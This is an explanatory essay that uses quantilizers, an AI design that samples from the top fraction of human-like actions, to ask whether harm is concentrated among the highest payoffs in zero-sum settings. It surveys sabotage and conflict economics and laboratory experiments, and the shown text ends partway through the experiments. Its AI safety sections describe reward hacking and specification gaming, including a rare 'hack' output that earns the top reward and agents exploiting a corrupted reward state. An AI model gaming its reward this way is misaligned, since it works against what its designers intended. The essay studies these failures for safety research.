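# Do the highest human payoffs involve more harm in zero-sum settings than in positive-sum ones?

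## What a quantilizer is and why harm among top payoffs matters to it

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI agent that starts from the actions people would take in the same situation, keeps the top-scoring fraction of them, and picks one of those at random. A conventional agent instead takes the action it finds that scores highest on its goal. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the idea in a paper for a workshop at the AAAI-16 conference on artificial intelligence.

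She was concerned about goals that leave something out. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of the work, describes an agent that tries to win money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't mention market crashes. If causing a crash is profitable, a maximizer has no reason to avoid it. Human traders almost never cause a crash, so an agent that stays close to what traders do will rarely cause one either, even with the same goal.

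How much protection this gives depends on what people's most successful actions are like. If the traders, founders and athletes who do best mostly do ordinary things unusually well, a draw from the top is about as safe as a draw from the middle, but if they mostly cheat, the quantilizer will mostly pick actions that involve cheating. One plausible guess is that the most successful actions involve more harm where people can gain only at someone else's expense than where they get rich by making something new.

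Quantilizers are still mostly theoretical. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, discusses limited optimization as one of several ways to stop AI systems from exploiting badly specified goals. It says that most of these methods are untested in frontier systems, and that more experiments are needed to learn how much they reduce performance in exchange for safety.

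### From human actions to a random draw

Suppose the task is to write an advertisement for a used car. The *base distribution* is the set of ads people would write, each with the probability that a person would write it. A utility function scores each ad by the price the seller can expect to get. The quantilizer ranks the ads by score and keeps the top ads that together make up a chosen fraction *q* of the total probability. It then draws one of these at random, and an ad that people are twice as likely to write is twice as likely to be drawn.

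With *q* = 0.1, the agent writes a random ad from the best tenth of those a person might write. With *q* = 1, it imitates people. As *q* shrinks toward zero, it turns into a maximizer, though it can still choose only things a person might do. A rough way to build a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 is to generate a thousand human-like ads, keep the hundred with the highest scores, and pick one of those at random.

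### The cost bound

Write p(a) for the probability of an action *a* in the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The top slice held a total probability of *q*, and it now has to hold a total of 1, so every probability inside it grows by a factor of 1/q. Actions below the slice drop to zero, and an action that straddles the edge gets whatever probability is left over. No action, then, becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was among people, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves as a lemma. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative:

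expected cost of the quantilizer = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) · c(a)

= (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

In Taylor's examples, a 0.1-quantilizer causes on average at most 10 times as much harm as a draw from the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. The scheme is attractive because the designer doesn't need to know what the harm is, and people worry most about the harms they forgot to specify.

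No other rule achieves more utility while guaranteeing the same limit on hidden cost. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as people make it, and the entire hidden cost fell on that action, the rule would break the limit. The designer can't rule this out, so a guarantee that holds for every possible cost requires capping the probability of each action a at p(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the most utility under this cap by giving each action its maximum probability, starting with the highest-ranked, until the probabilities add up to 1.

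The full guarantee requires that costs are never negative. Carey splits an action's true performance into the explicit reward the designer wrote down and an implicit reward the designer left out. If the implicit part can only be zero or negative, and averages no worse than −k among the human demonstrations, the quantilizer loses at most k/q from it. If the implicit part can also be positive, up to some ceiling, the guarantee is weaker, and with no ceiling there is no guarantee.

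Suppose nine tenths of human actions each bring a hidden benefit of 100, and the top-scoring tenth each bring a hidden loss of 900. The average hidden effect is zero, so the base distribution looks safe, but a 0.1-quantilizer would cause a loss of 900 every time. This could easily happen with innovation, because inventors often benefit people who never pay them. That is a good reason to count harm gross, without subtracting benefits to other people.

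Ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, according to MIRI. Over three separate choices, a 0.1-quantilizer can be up to 1,000 times as likely as people to take a particular sequence of actions. If the harms from each choice simply add up, the total still stays within ten times the human level. That limit no longer applies if the harm comes from the combination of actions, such as a series of small trades that together corner a market.

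### Harm level and concentration ratio

The bound describes a worst case. To find the actual figure, two quantities are enough. The *harm level* is the average harm across the whole base distribution. The *concentration ratio* is the average harm in the top slice divided by the harm level. Multiply them and the result is the quantilizer's expected harm:

expected harm = harm level × concentration ratio.

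If the top slice contains a share *s* of all the harm that people do, the concentration ratio equals s/q. Since *s* cannot exceed 1, the ratio cannot exceed 1/q, and it equals 1/q only when all the harm lies in the top slice.

In the car-ad example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ads, and 10 of them lie about the mileage, each costing the buyer 1,000 dollars. The harm level is then 10 dollars per ad. If the lies have nothing to do with the price a seller gets, about one of the ten will be in the top hundred, the concentration ratio is 1, and a 0.1-quantilizer does 10 dollars of harm per ad, the same as people do. If five of the ten are in the top hundred, the ratio is 5 and the expected harm is 50 dollars. The quantilizer reaches its limit of 100 dollars only if all ten are there because lying reliably leads to a high price. If buyers spot the lies and walk away, the ratio can fall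 below 1. The top hundred may then contain no lying ads, in which case the quantilizer lies less often than people do.

When harm is much more common in one field than in another, the field with the lower ratio can have the higher expected harm. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 ads are dishonest. Even if all of the top hundred are dishonest, that is only twice the average rate, so the ratio can be at most 2. Yet the expected harm in that case is 1,000 dollars per ad, ten times the worst result in the more honest market, where the ratio is 10. If everyone cheats, the ratio is exactly 1 and the base distribution is useless for safety.

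The ratio also depends on how thin the slice is. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a three-output example that shows this neatly, although its subject is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a language model toward outputs that a learned reward model scores highly. The model produces a good output 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a rare "hack" 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Across ordinary outputs the reward tracks quality fairly well, and still the worst output has the highest reward. If harm means the shortfall from an acceptability of 1, a quantilizer on this distribution would do as follows:

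| *q* | What the draw contains | Average harm | Concentration ratio | Maximum ratio (1/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all three outputs | 0.257 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 96% good, 4% hack | 0.120 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 80% good, 20% hack | 0.200 | 0.78 | 10 |
| 0.02 | hack only | 0.600 | 2.33 | 50 |

At *q* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer does less harm than the base distribution. Below about *q* = 0.06 it does more, and at *q* = 0.02 the slice contains only the hack. So a finding about the top tenth of earners may not hold for the top hundredth, and we can learn little from either group about the few dozen richest people in a country.

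Alignment researchers sometimes plot actions by their proxy score (the imperfect measure that stands in for what the designer wants) and their hidden harm. In the favorable case, most actions have low scores and do little harm. A thin band of actions extends toward higher scores, and harm stays low along most of it, but the few actions at the far end have extreme scores and do enormous harm. A quantilizer can do well here if its cutoff falls along the band. A large *q* fills the slice it samples from with mediocre actions, while a very small *q* leaves only the harmful ones at the far end.

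In the unfavorable case, every high-scoring action also does a lot of harm. No choice of *q* helps, because there are no low-harm actions near the top to draw. This is a fault in the proxy, and a maximizer using it would do no better.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, describes a version of the unfavorable case. The agent's reward signal is wrong and far too high in one state, and many policies earn top scores by passing through that state in different ways. Choosing at random among them therefore makes the agent no safer. A human counterpart would be a test in which everyone near the top had bought the same leaked exam paper. The proposed remedy is to make sure that the sampled policies get their reward from different states. If a policy collects reward from many states, they are very unlikely to all be corrupt.

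There is also some theoretical support for the favorable picture. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes agents that follow a proxy for the true goal. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the proxy brings about catastrophe, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want. If a soft constraint keeps the agent close to a base distribution, even a small amount of information can be enough to beat present performance, provided some of the available policies are better than others. This constraint is gentler than a quantilizer's hard cutoff. The result shows only that some proxy works this way for an agent under tight enough constraints, and we would need evidence about people to know whether profit or rank is such a proxy.

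### What counts as payoff and as harm

*Payoff* here means the kind of success being ranked, such as the money, score or rank that an action brings to the person who takes it. A quantilizer ranks actions by the utility function its designer supplies, so evidence about human payoffs applies most directly when that function measures the same kind of success, as with an agent whose goal is profit. How rich people behave is less relevant to an agent whose goal is to cure a disease.

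A quantilizer ranks actions by expected payoff, but records of top performers show actual payoffs. Some people reach the top by luck, and if that luck is unrelated to harm, it brings the measured concentration ratio closer to 1 than it should be. Risky misconduct can have the opposite effect. A fraud that usually ends in ruin but occasionally makes a fortune will appear among the top payoffs when it succeeds, even though its expected payoff was poor and a quantilizer with good forecasts would have ranked it low.

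*Harm* means loss that someone imposes on others through deception, coercion, sabotage, rule-breaking or uncompensated side effects. Sabotage is effort spent on lowering a rival's result instead of raising one's own. A rival's loss to a better product does not count as harm. John Stuart Mill drew much the same line in *On Liberty*, where he observed that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination benefits from the disappointment of others. He held that society gives the losers no right to be spared that disappointment, and steps in only when the winner used "fraud or treachery, and force."

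Mill's reason was the general interest, but there is also a more practical reason not to count a rival's loss as harm. In a contest over a fixed sum, every dollar the winner gains is a dollar somebody else loses. If those losses counted as harm, the largest payoffs would be the most harmful in every such contest, even an honest chess tournament, and the claim that top payoffs involve more harm in zero-sum settings would be true by definition. Someone might fairly object that an AI that beat everyone in every market by honest means could still leave many people poor. For that reason, rivals' losses should be counted separately rather than ignored.

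### Zero-sum for whom?

A setting is *zero-sum* for a group of people if their gains and losses always add up to a constant. It is *positive-sum* if actions can raise the group's total. Four friends playing poker for cash are in a zero-sum game because the money only changes hands. Two people who trade a bicycle for a guitar can both be better off, so the trade is positive-sum.

Whether a game is zero-sum or positive-sum depends on whose payoffs are counted. If the four friends play in a casino that takes a cut of each pot, they lose money as a group, but they and the casino together break even.

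Whether an agreement is positive-sum can depend on who is counted, as cartels show. A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to stop competing, usually to keep prices up. Suppose some firms can make a product for 6 dollars a unit, and competition holds the price at 7, at which they sell 100 units for a total profit of 100 dollars. If they agree to charge 10, sales fall to 80 units and profit rises to 320 dollars. The agreement is positive-sum for the firms, which gain 220 dollars. But the remaining customers pay 240 dollars more than before, and the 20 who stop buying lose perhaps another 30 dollars of value between them. If buyers are counted too, the agreement causes a net loss of 50 dollars.

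By contrast, a firm that leaves the cartel and cuts its price back to 7 dollars hurts the other sellers but helps buyers by more than the sellers lose. Someone who looked only at the firms would see the cartel as cooperative and the price war as destructive, and would misjudge which is better for everyone else. Under the definition of harm above, the cartel's overcharge counts as harm wherever price fixing is illegal, but the sales that rivals lose to a cheaper seller do not.

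*Rank-based reward*, meaning pay or prizes that depend on doing better than others whatever the absolute result, needs the same care. A fixed prize for the first team to develop a vaccine is zero-sum among the teams in prize money, but very much positive-sum once patients are counted. Much innovation combines competition for position with large gains for people outside the contest, so a whole field such as "business" or "science" is seldom entirely zero-sum or entirely positive-sum.

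### Three separate questions

If people lie, cheat and sabotage more when they can gain only at each other's expense, a quantilizer inherits the extra harm at every value of *q*, including *q* = 1, where it only imitates them. The designer could not remove that harm by raising *q*, and would have to find better-behaved people to imitate or a different task.

Do zero-sum settings have a different concentration ratio, which concerns the additional harm that comes from favoring high payoffs? A zero-sum setting could have plenty of cheating spread evenly across payoffs, while a positive-sum setting could have very little cheating, with nearly all of it among the winners. A less strict *q* would help a good deal in that positive-sum setting.

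Payoff structure may not be the main cause of either. Fields that differ in who gains from whom also tend to differ in, for example, how closely anyone checks for cheating, how much money is at stake and what sort of person joins. A sport with regular drug tests and a young industry with no regulator differ in policing at least as much as in payoff structure. A better test of the structure's effect would have similar people do the same task under the same supervision, and change only the rule that turns results into rewards.

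## What theory predicts about the amount of harm and who uses it

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, studied firms that pay workers by rank, so that the better of two workers gets a promotion and a raise. They found that if workers do not care about risk, prizes for rank can bring out the same efficient effort as paying each worker for their own output. In this model, a worker could get ahead only by working harder. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, considered workers who can also get ahead by damaging each other's work.

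### Sabotage for a promotion

Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004), in *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, restate Lazear's model in a simple form. Two workers compete for one promotion, and for each of them

output = own effort − rival's sabotage + luck.

Whoever produces more gets the higher of two wages. Sabotage might mean hiding information from a colleague or spoiling their work. It takes time and carries some risk of punishment, and each extra unit is more burdensome to the saboteur than the last.

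A worker keeps adding sabotage until the last unit costs as much as it brings in. What it brings in is the gap between the two wages times the increase in the chance of winning. One more unit changes the winner only if the two outputs would otherwise have been almost level. So if both workers behave alike, the increase equals the probability density, at zero, of the difference between one worker's luck and the other's:

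wage gap × density of luck at a tie = marginal cost of sabotage.

Suppose the wage gap is 100 and the density is 0.04, which corresponds to a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 10. One more unit of sabotage then raises the chance of winning by about 4 percentage points, which is worth 4 percent of 100, or 4. If the marginal cost of sabotage is 2*s*, where *s* is the amount, each worker stops at *s* = 2, where the marginal cost reaches 4. A unit of effort is also worth 4, because raising one's own output by a unit improves the chance of winning as much as lowering the rival's does. If the marginal cost of effort equals the amount of effort, each worker puts in 4 units, loses 2 to the rival's sabotage, and produces 2 on average. Both workers sabotage equally, so each still wins half the time.

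Now suppose the firm pays each worker 4 for every unit they produce, whatever the other one does. Effort stays at 4. Sabotage still costs something but no longer brings any gain, so *s* = 0 and each worker produces 4. That is twice as much as before, with the same people doing the same task.

The condition also implies that sabotage grows with the wage gap and shrinks as luck plays a larger part, since a tie is then less likely. If the firm cuts the gap to 50, sabotage falls from 2 to 1, but effort halves too. Lazear uses the fall in sabotage to explain why firms might narrow salary differences when they judge workers against each other. In *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of this literature, Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) note, however, that sabotage doesn't depend on the gap under very restrictive assumptions about production and costs.

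They also give a well-known anecdote about Microsoft under Steve Ballmer, where managers graded employees against each other, with bonuses for those at the top and a risk of dismissal for those at the bottom. One engineer said that people openly sabotaged each other's efforts, often by withholding information.

Payment for absolute results doesn't always remove the motive, though. It does in the example only because one worker's output has no effect on the other's pay. In the 1890s, according to the survey, the owner of the National Cash Register Company sent men to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel the orders they had just placed. No one had set up a contest with a fixed prize, and cash registers were a useful new product. But a shop that canceled its order might buy from National Cash Register instead.

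### Producing or taking

Unlike the workers in the promotion contest, people in a second family of models can take each other's output. In these models, which the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas helped to develop, each person divides their resources between producing and seizing, with no court or police to stop the seizing.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, set out a standard version. Two people pool what they produce and fight over it, and the winner takes all of it. In the simplest case, a person's chance of winning equals their share of the weapons. Suppose two farmers each have 100 days of labor, and a day of farming yields one sack of grain. With no weapons, they would harvest 200 sacks. But if one farmer is unarmed, the other can take everything with a single spear, so neither will stay unarmed. In equilibrium, each spends 50 days making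 weapons. They harvest 100 sacks between them, and each expects to get 50 instead of the 100 they could have had if neither had armed. Wittenberg, in *To Prey or Not to Prey?*, describes this kind of model as a continuous prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by taking a little more from the other and both end up worse off.

The farmers spend half their time on coercion even though they are in a positive-sum setting, where either of them can raise the total by farming more. So harm can be high without a fixed total, but only if people can gain by reducing or taking what others have. Weak property rights make that possible even where there is plenty of value to create.

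Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, show that spending on weapons depends heavily on enforcement and custom. Suppose two parties have a joint income of 100, none of it secure, and divide it in proportion to their weapons. Each spends 25 on weapons. If the state makes 80 of the 100 secure, each spends only 5. If both accept a custom of splitting the disputed part equally regardless of weapons, they spend nothing. In their model, the custom is stable only if a fight would destroy at least half of what is in dispute. Otherwise one side could gain by buying a few weapons and attacking its unarmed neighbor.

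More valuable property can also lead to more conflict. In a related model, two groups compete for land that produces oil, the country's main export, and their spending on weapons rises in proportion to the world price of oil. Over some range of prices, a higher oil price makes the country poorer, because the groups' extra spending on fighting exceeds their extra income from oil. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite Dube and Vargas's study of the Colombian conflict, in which the 137% rise in oil prices from 1998 to 2005 led to an additional 14% increase in paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality. An invention that makes a resource more valuable could therefore raise the harm level around that resource, even though the invention itself is positive-sum.

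### When everyone does the same harm

So far the theory matches the common guess that people do more harm when they can gain at each other's expense, but it doesn't yet give any reason to think that winners do more harm than losers. In the promotion example, both workers choose *s* = 2, and whoever has better luck wins. Across many such pairs, winners and losers sabotage equally, so the harm level is 2 and the concentration ratio is 1.

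A quantilizer that learned from these workers would also sabotage at 2, whether *q* was 1 or 0.001. Likewise, one that learned from the farmers would spend 50 days on weapons, as both of them do. In settings like these, changing the cutoff doesn't affect safety.

Harm concentrates among the people with the highest payoffs only if people differ in how much harm they do and those who do more come out ahead. Many ordinary differences between people don't have this effect. Suppose one farmer has 130 days of labor and the other has 70. Both still spend 50 days on weapons, and each still wins half the time. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side puts a larger share of its resources into fighting because it has more to gain from taking than from producing.

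In the promotion contest too, winners and losers still do the same amount of harm when one worker has a head start. If one worker is better by 10 units of output, that worker wins about 84% of the time. Both reduce their sabotage from 2 to about 1.2 because a close finish is now less likely. The reduction is equal because the probability density of a close finish, which determines how much each one sabotages, is the same for both workers.

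Even if workers differ in their willingness to do harm, harm may not be concentrated among the winners. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi divide workers into hawks, who find sabotage easy, and doves, who find it unpleasant but find honest effort easy. Suppose each type finds its easier activity half as burdensome as the other, and keep the wage gap and the luck as before. The hawk puts in 4 units of effort and 8 of sabotage, and the dove 8 units of effort and 4 of sabotage. The hawk does twice as much harm, but the dove's extra work exactly offsets this, so each wins half the time and the concentration ratio is still 1. Each worker's sabotage cancels the other's effort, so average net output is zero for both.

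### When the more harmful side wins

That even result depends on the dove's compensating advantage. If honest effort costs both the same, the hawk still sabotages twice as much as the dove and now wins about 65% of the time. Suppose half the workers are hawks. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 that ranks actions by their chance of winning would copy only the hawks, and its harm would be a third above the average. If it ranked them by actual wins instead, it would also copy some lucky doves, and its harm would be only about a tenth above the average.

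In the farming model, being bad at farming can have the same effect. Suppose one farmer gets four sacks of grain from a day's work and the other gets one. The better farmer gives up four sacks for each day spent on weapons, and the worse farmer gives up only one. The better farmer therefore spends about 42 days on weapons and the worse one about 83. Together they harvest 250 sacks, of which the worse farmer grew 17. But the worse farmer wins two fights out of three and so can expect 167 sacks, while the better farmer can expect 83.

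Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, found that, other things being equal, the people whose resources would be worth most in a secure market have the least power without one. As a historical parallel, Skaperdas and Vaidya mention the knights and lords who lived better than the peasants they ruled. They add that this inverse relation is only a tendency, and that the person who comes out ahead may also be the better producer.

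Ability can have the opposite effect in a contest where nobody can seize anything. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model by Deutscher and colleagues in which weaker contestants gain less from honest effort and so turn to sabotage. If these contestants still lose more often than they win, the winners do less harm than average and the concentration ratio is below 1.

With three or more contestants, the strongest are often sabotaged the most, because everyone else has the most to gain from holding them back. The strongest may therefore stay out of the contest, which leaves mediocre contestants to win. Those who do enter may avoid taking an early lead, since the leader becomes a target in later rounds. In both cases sabotage changes who is at the top, so it is hard to predict whether the people at the top sabotage more.

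Tachibanaki and Takeuchi also looked for hawks in a survey of 1,861 white-collar employees at large Japanese firms. They found that employees with higher wages tended to be more hawkish, and suggest this may mean that hawks won the competition for promotion. The evidence is weak because they measured hawkishness by answers about ambition and attitudes to work, and the answer with the most weight was whether the person expected to be promoted. Well-paid people have good reason to expect promotion even if they have never harmed a colleague.

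### How thin slices pick out a harmful method

The hawks and the worse farmer did only a third more harm than average, partly because half the population behaved as they did. Harm can be far more concentrated when few people do it. Suppose 5% of human demonstrations use a harmful method, such as a banned drug or a false claim in an advertisement. Suppose also that payoffs in the other 95% follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and that the harmful method adds 1 to the payoff and changes nothing else.

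The harmful cases then make up about 18% of the top tenth, 36% of the top hundredth and 54% of the top thousandth. Dividing by 5% gives concentration ratios of about 3.6, 7 and 11. The reason is that a normal distribution thins out faster and faster toward the top. At a payoff of *x*, the odds that a demonstration is harmful are

(0.05 / 0.95) × e^(x − 0.5),

so each further unit of payoff multiplies the odds by about 2.7. As *q* shrinks, nearly every demonstration in the slice becomes harmful. The ratio can't exceed 20 here, since one demonstration in twenty is harmful.

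If the harmful method adds nothing to the payoff, harmful cases make up 5% of every slice. If it lowers the payoff by 0.5, perhaps because customers find out and leave, they make up about 2% of the top tenth and 1.2% of the top hundredth. Even a fairly small penalty protects the quantilizer a good deal, and in this case the protection improves as *q* gets smaller.

How often people who use the method reach the top depends on the net difference between their results and those of people who don't. A drug might add 1 to an athlete's result, but if the athletes who take it would otherwise be 1 below average, they reach the top no more often than anyone else. If the most able athletes are also the most willing to take it, users will be more concentrated at the top than the drug's effect alone would suggest.

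### When payoffs have a heavy tail

In many settings, a few people earn thousands of times as much as the typical person. Economists often describe the upper end of such payoffs with a Pareto distribution. In the simplest version, the chance that a payoff exceeds *x* is x^(−α), for every *x* above 1. A smaller α makes very large payoffs more likely. With α = 1.1, the top 1% of people receive about two thirds of the total.

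Suppose again that a fraction *p* of demonstrations use a harmful method, and that this time the method doubles the payoff. The chance that a doubled payoff exceeds *x* is the chance that the original exceeds x/2, which is 2^α times as large as before. Once the cutoff is at least 2, the harmful share of the slice is

p·2^α / (1 − p + p·2^α).

This formula doesn't include *q*. With *p* = 5% and α = 1.1, the harmful share is about 10% for any *q* below roughly one half, so the proportion of cheats would be the same among the richest 0.01% as among the richest 10%.

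With the same method and a lighter tail, harmful cases make up more of the top slice, about 17% if α is 2 and about 30% if α is 3. This is because doubling a payoff moves a person further up the ranking when most people earn similar amounts than when honest payoffs differ enormously. A method that only adds a fixed sum, such as padding an expense account, makes almost no difference at the top when payoffs are very unequal.

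The constant ratio also depends on the exact shape of the tail. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the payoff follows a bell curve, can also produce great inequality. But doubling a payoff adds a fixed amount to its logarithm, so the earlier calculation applies again and the harmful share rises toward 100% as *q* shrinks. It may be hard to tell a Pareto tail from a lognormal one with a few hundred observations, but the two have very different implications for a quantilizer with a very small *q*.

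### When harmful and honest payoffs have different tails

So far the harmful method has shifted or stretched the same payoff distribution, but it might also change the distribution's shape. If one group's payoffs have a heavier tail, that group makes up nearly all of the cases at high enough payoffs, even if it is rare or does worse on average. Suppose 5% of demonstrations are harmful, with a tail exponent of α = 1.5, and the rest are harmless, with α = 2. The chance of exceeding a payoff of *x* is then x^0.5 times as large for a harmful demonstration as for a harmless one, and this factor grows without limit as *x* rises. If the exponents were swapped, the harmful share would shrink toward zero instead.

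The table gives the harmful share of the top slice in each of these cases.

| Honest payoffs | Payoffs with the harmful method | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 higher | 18% | 36% | 54% |
| Normal | the same | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Normal | 0.5 lower | 2% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | doubled | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 1 higher | 5.7% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | Pareto, α = 1.5 | 9% | 15% | 24% |
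| Pareto, α = 1.5 | Pareto, α = 2 | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Even when harmful cases have the heavier tail, they may become the majority only at very small values of *q*. In the sixth row, they don't make up half the slice until *q* is about 0.000015, or 15 people in a million. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would still pick a harmful case less than half the time. Knowing which tail is heavier therefore tells us little about ordinary values of *q* unless we also know the sizes involved.

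Greater variability in payoffs can have a similar effect without a Pareto distribution. Suppose the harmful method lowers the average payoff by 0.5 but raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5. It still accounts for about 14% of the top 1% of payoffs and 34% of the top 0.1%. A quantilizer that forecasts payoffs well will rank the skilled frauds near the top if the extra variation arises because some people are better at fraud than others, but it will rank the method low if the variation is only luck.

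It isn't obvious whether harmful or harmless gains should have the heavier tail. A thief can't take more than the victims own, and large frauds attract more investigators than small ones, while an inventor can sell the same idea to millions of people. But a firm that illegally shuts out its rivals can collect the profits of a whole market, which can be billions in a large one. Economists have measured how heavy the tail of innovation payoffs is, but the argument also requires separate measurements for harmful and harmless innovation.

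### Fixed prizes and open-ended gains

A fixed prize limits how much anyone can gain from harm, but it doesn't limit how much harm concentrates among the winners, because a quantilizer uses only the order of the actions. If an athlete's chance of winning rises with performance, ranking actions by expected prize gives the same order as ranking them by expected performance, so the top slice contains the same actions. Doubling the prize, or replacing it with an unlimited bonus for speed, leaves that slice unchanged as long as people behave as before. The reward can affect the ratio only by changing what people do or who takes part.

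How closely matched the contestants are matters more. In the normal example, the harmful method adds 1 and the standard deviation among honest contestants is also 1. If the standard deviation were half as large, people using the method would make up about 85% of the top hundredth, up from 36%. In an Olympic final, where a few hundredths of a second may separate the medals, a small advantage can easily decide the result. In a field where the best people are a thousand times as successful as the average, the method would have to multiply a person's payoff many times over to have the same effect.

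This gives some support to the idea that harm is more concentrated in zero-sum settings, since contest organizers often try to match contestants evenly. But that support depends on the even matching, which many positive-sum fields also have. For example, a hundred programmers of similar skill might sell similar apps in a growing market, where a few fake reviews would be enough to put one of them at the top.

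The number of contestants for each prize also affects how much harm an observer finds among the winners. When two people compete, half of them win, so the winners can do at most twice the average harm. With a hundred entrants and one prize, only the top 1% win. If 5% of entrants then take a drug that adds one standard deviation to normally distributed performance, about a third of the winners will have taken it. Sabotage, by contrast, is most useful when there are only a few contestants, because ruining the work of one rival out of 99 leaves 98 others to beat.

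When gains are open-ended, property is secure, and one person's success doesn't reduce another's, people have no reason to hurt rivals, but they still have reason to deceive customers or pollute a river. The theory therefore predicts a lower harm level, but under it the concentration ratio could be anything from close to zero to the maximum.

The two effects can oppose each other. Compare a contest in which everyone does 2 units of harm with a market in which 5% of people do 10 units each and the others do none. A quantilizer that imitates people at random does 2 units of harm in the contest and 0.5 in the market. If the harmful method adds 1 to a normally distributed payoff, the quantilizer's harm in the market rises to about 1.8 at *q* = 0.1 and 3.6 at *q* = 0.01, while its harm in the contest stays at 2. It is therefore safer in the market when *q* is above roughly 0.08 and safer in the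 contest when *q* is below that. If payoffs in the market instead have a Pareto tail with α = 1.1 and the method doubles them, the harm there is only about 1 unit at both values of *q*, and the market is safer at every *q*.

The first prediction, that rank-based reward leads to more harm, assumes only that people respond to incentives, that harming a rival improves their own chances, and that punishment, conscience and, in repeated games, fear of retaliation don't deter them. The prediction that the contest produces the same 2 units of harm at every payoff level also requires contestants to be alike, or to differ only in ways that cancel out. If half of them are hawks who do twice as much harm as the doves and win more often, harm in the contest is also higher among the top payoffs, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 does about 2.7 units of harm even though the average is still 2.

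## Laboratory experiments that vary how people are paid

Sabotage among coworkers is hard to measure because people hide it. In a laboratory, a researcher can change only the pay rule and record every harmful act. Most of these experiments measure how much harm participants do, but a few also show how the best-paid participants behaved.

### Contests in which workers can hurt each other

In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) turned Lazear's promotion contest into a game for 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt. Each group had one employer and three workers, who stayed together for 30 rounds. In each round the employer offered either a fixed wage or a contest, in which the worker with the highest output got a larger prize than the other two. Each worker then chose how much effort (0 to 100) and sabotage (0 to 50) to use, and paid for both. A unit of effort raised the worker's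 own output by one, and a unit of sabotage lowered each rival's output by one. Luck could raise or lower each worker's output by up to 60 units. The instructions used neutral language and described the two choices as numbers A and B.

Workers chose 5.7 units of sabotage on average under fixed wages and 11.0 in contests. Each extra 100 talers (the experiment's currency, worth half a cent each) between the winner's and the losers' pay led workers to add about 4 units of sabotage and 11 of effort. In theory, workers who only maximized their earnings would add about 8 and 29, so the actual workers responded in the expected direction but less than half as strongly.

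The theory also predicts no sabotage under fixed wages, but some workers sabotaged anyway. Sabotage of 5.7 units cost a worker less than 2 talers, or under a cent. It hurt the employer, who earned 3 talers for each unit of output, but not the other workers, whose wage was fixed. Some workers may have wanted to punish an employer who paid badly, and others may just have been trying out numbers. About half of the sabotage in the contests would probably have happened without any prize.

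Employers chose the contracts, so the groups with more contests might have differed in other ways. But when Harbring and Irlenbusch compared rounds within the same groups, sabotage was again higher in the contests.

The experiment had two other versions. In one, the instructions described a workplace and called the harmful number "sabotage." In the other, all four players could send each other messages.

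| Version | Sabotage under fixed wages | Sabotage in contests |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 5.7 | 11.0 |
| Workplace wording | 2.3 | 9.9 |
| Neutral wording, with messages | 1.4 | 8.2 |

The word "sabotage" put people off sabotaging others mainly when they had nothing to gain from it. In contests, sabotage was only slightly lower when the word was used (9.9 compared with 11.0), and the difference could be chance. Messages worked partly by changing the contract, because groups that could talk often agreed on a high fixed wage in return for hard work. Employers offered fixed wages 60% of the time with messages, compared with 29% without.

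Employers also seem to have anticipated sabotage. When Harbring and Irlenbusch removed the option to sabotage, employers chose contests about 85% of the time, up from 59%. If real employers also avoid contests when sabotage is easy, the workplaces that use contests may be ones where sabotage is unusually difficult. A survey of workplaces would then underestimate how much harm rank-based pay can cause.

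These figures are averages over all workers, so they measure the level of harm. They support the prediction that paying people by rank raises that level, at least when workers can sabotage each other at little loss to themselves and nobody punishes them for it.

### Undercounting a rival's work

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, had 160 students do real work. In groups of eight, the students spent half an hour printing letters and stuffing them into hand-addressed envelopes. Each student then counted everyone else's envelopes and rated the quality of one from each box. A US Postal Service letter carrier later counted and rated the same envelopes, which gave the researchers an independent measure to compare with the students' reports.

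Some groups of students earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others earned the same rate, and whoever produced the most also got a 25-dollar bonus. In one version of the contest, students' counts and ratings of each other's work helped determine everyone's pay and who won the bonus, so a student could gain by marking the others down.

Students marked each other down in that version. The letter carrier credited the average worker with 9.6 quality-adjusted envelopes, while the other students credited the average worker with 7.6, about a fifth less. In nine counts, students put a rival's output at zero. Under piece rates, students were if anything slightly generous to each other, crediting an average of 11.7 where the letter carrier credited 11.1.

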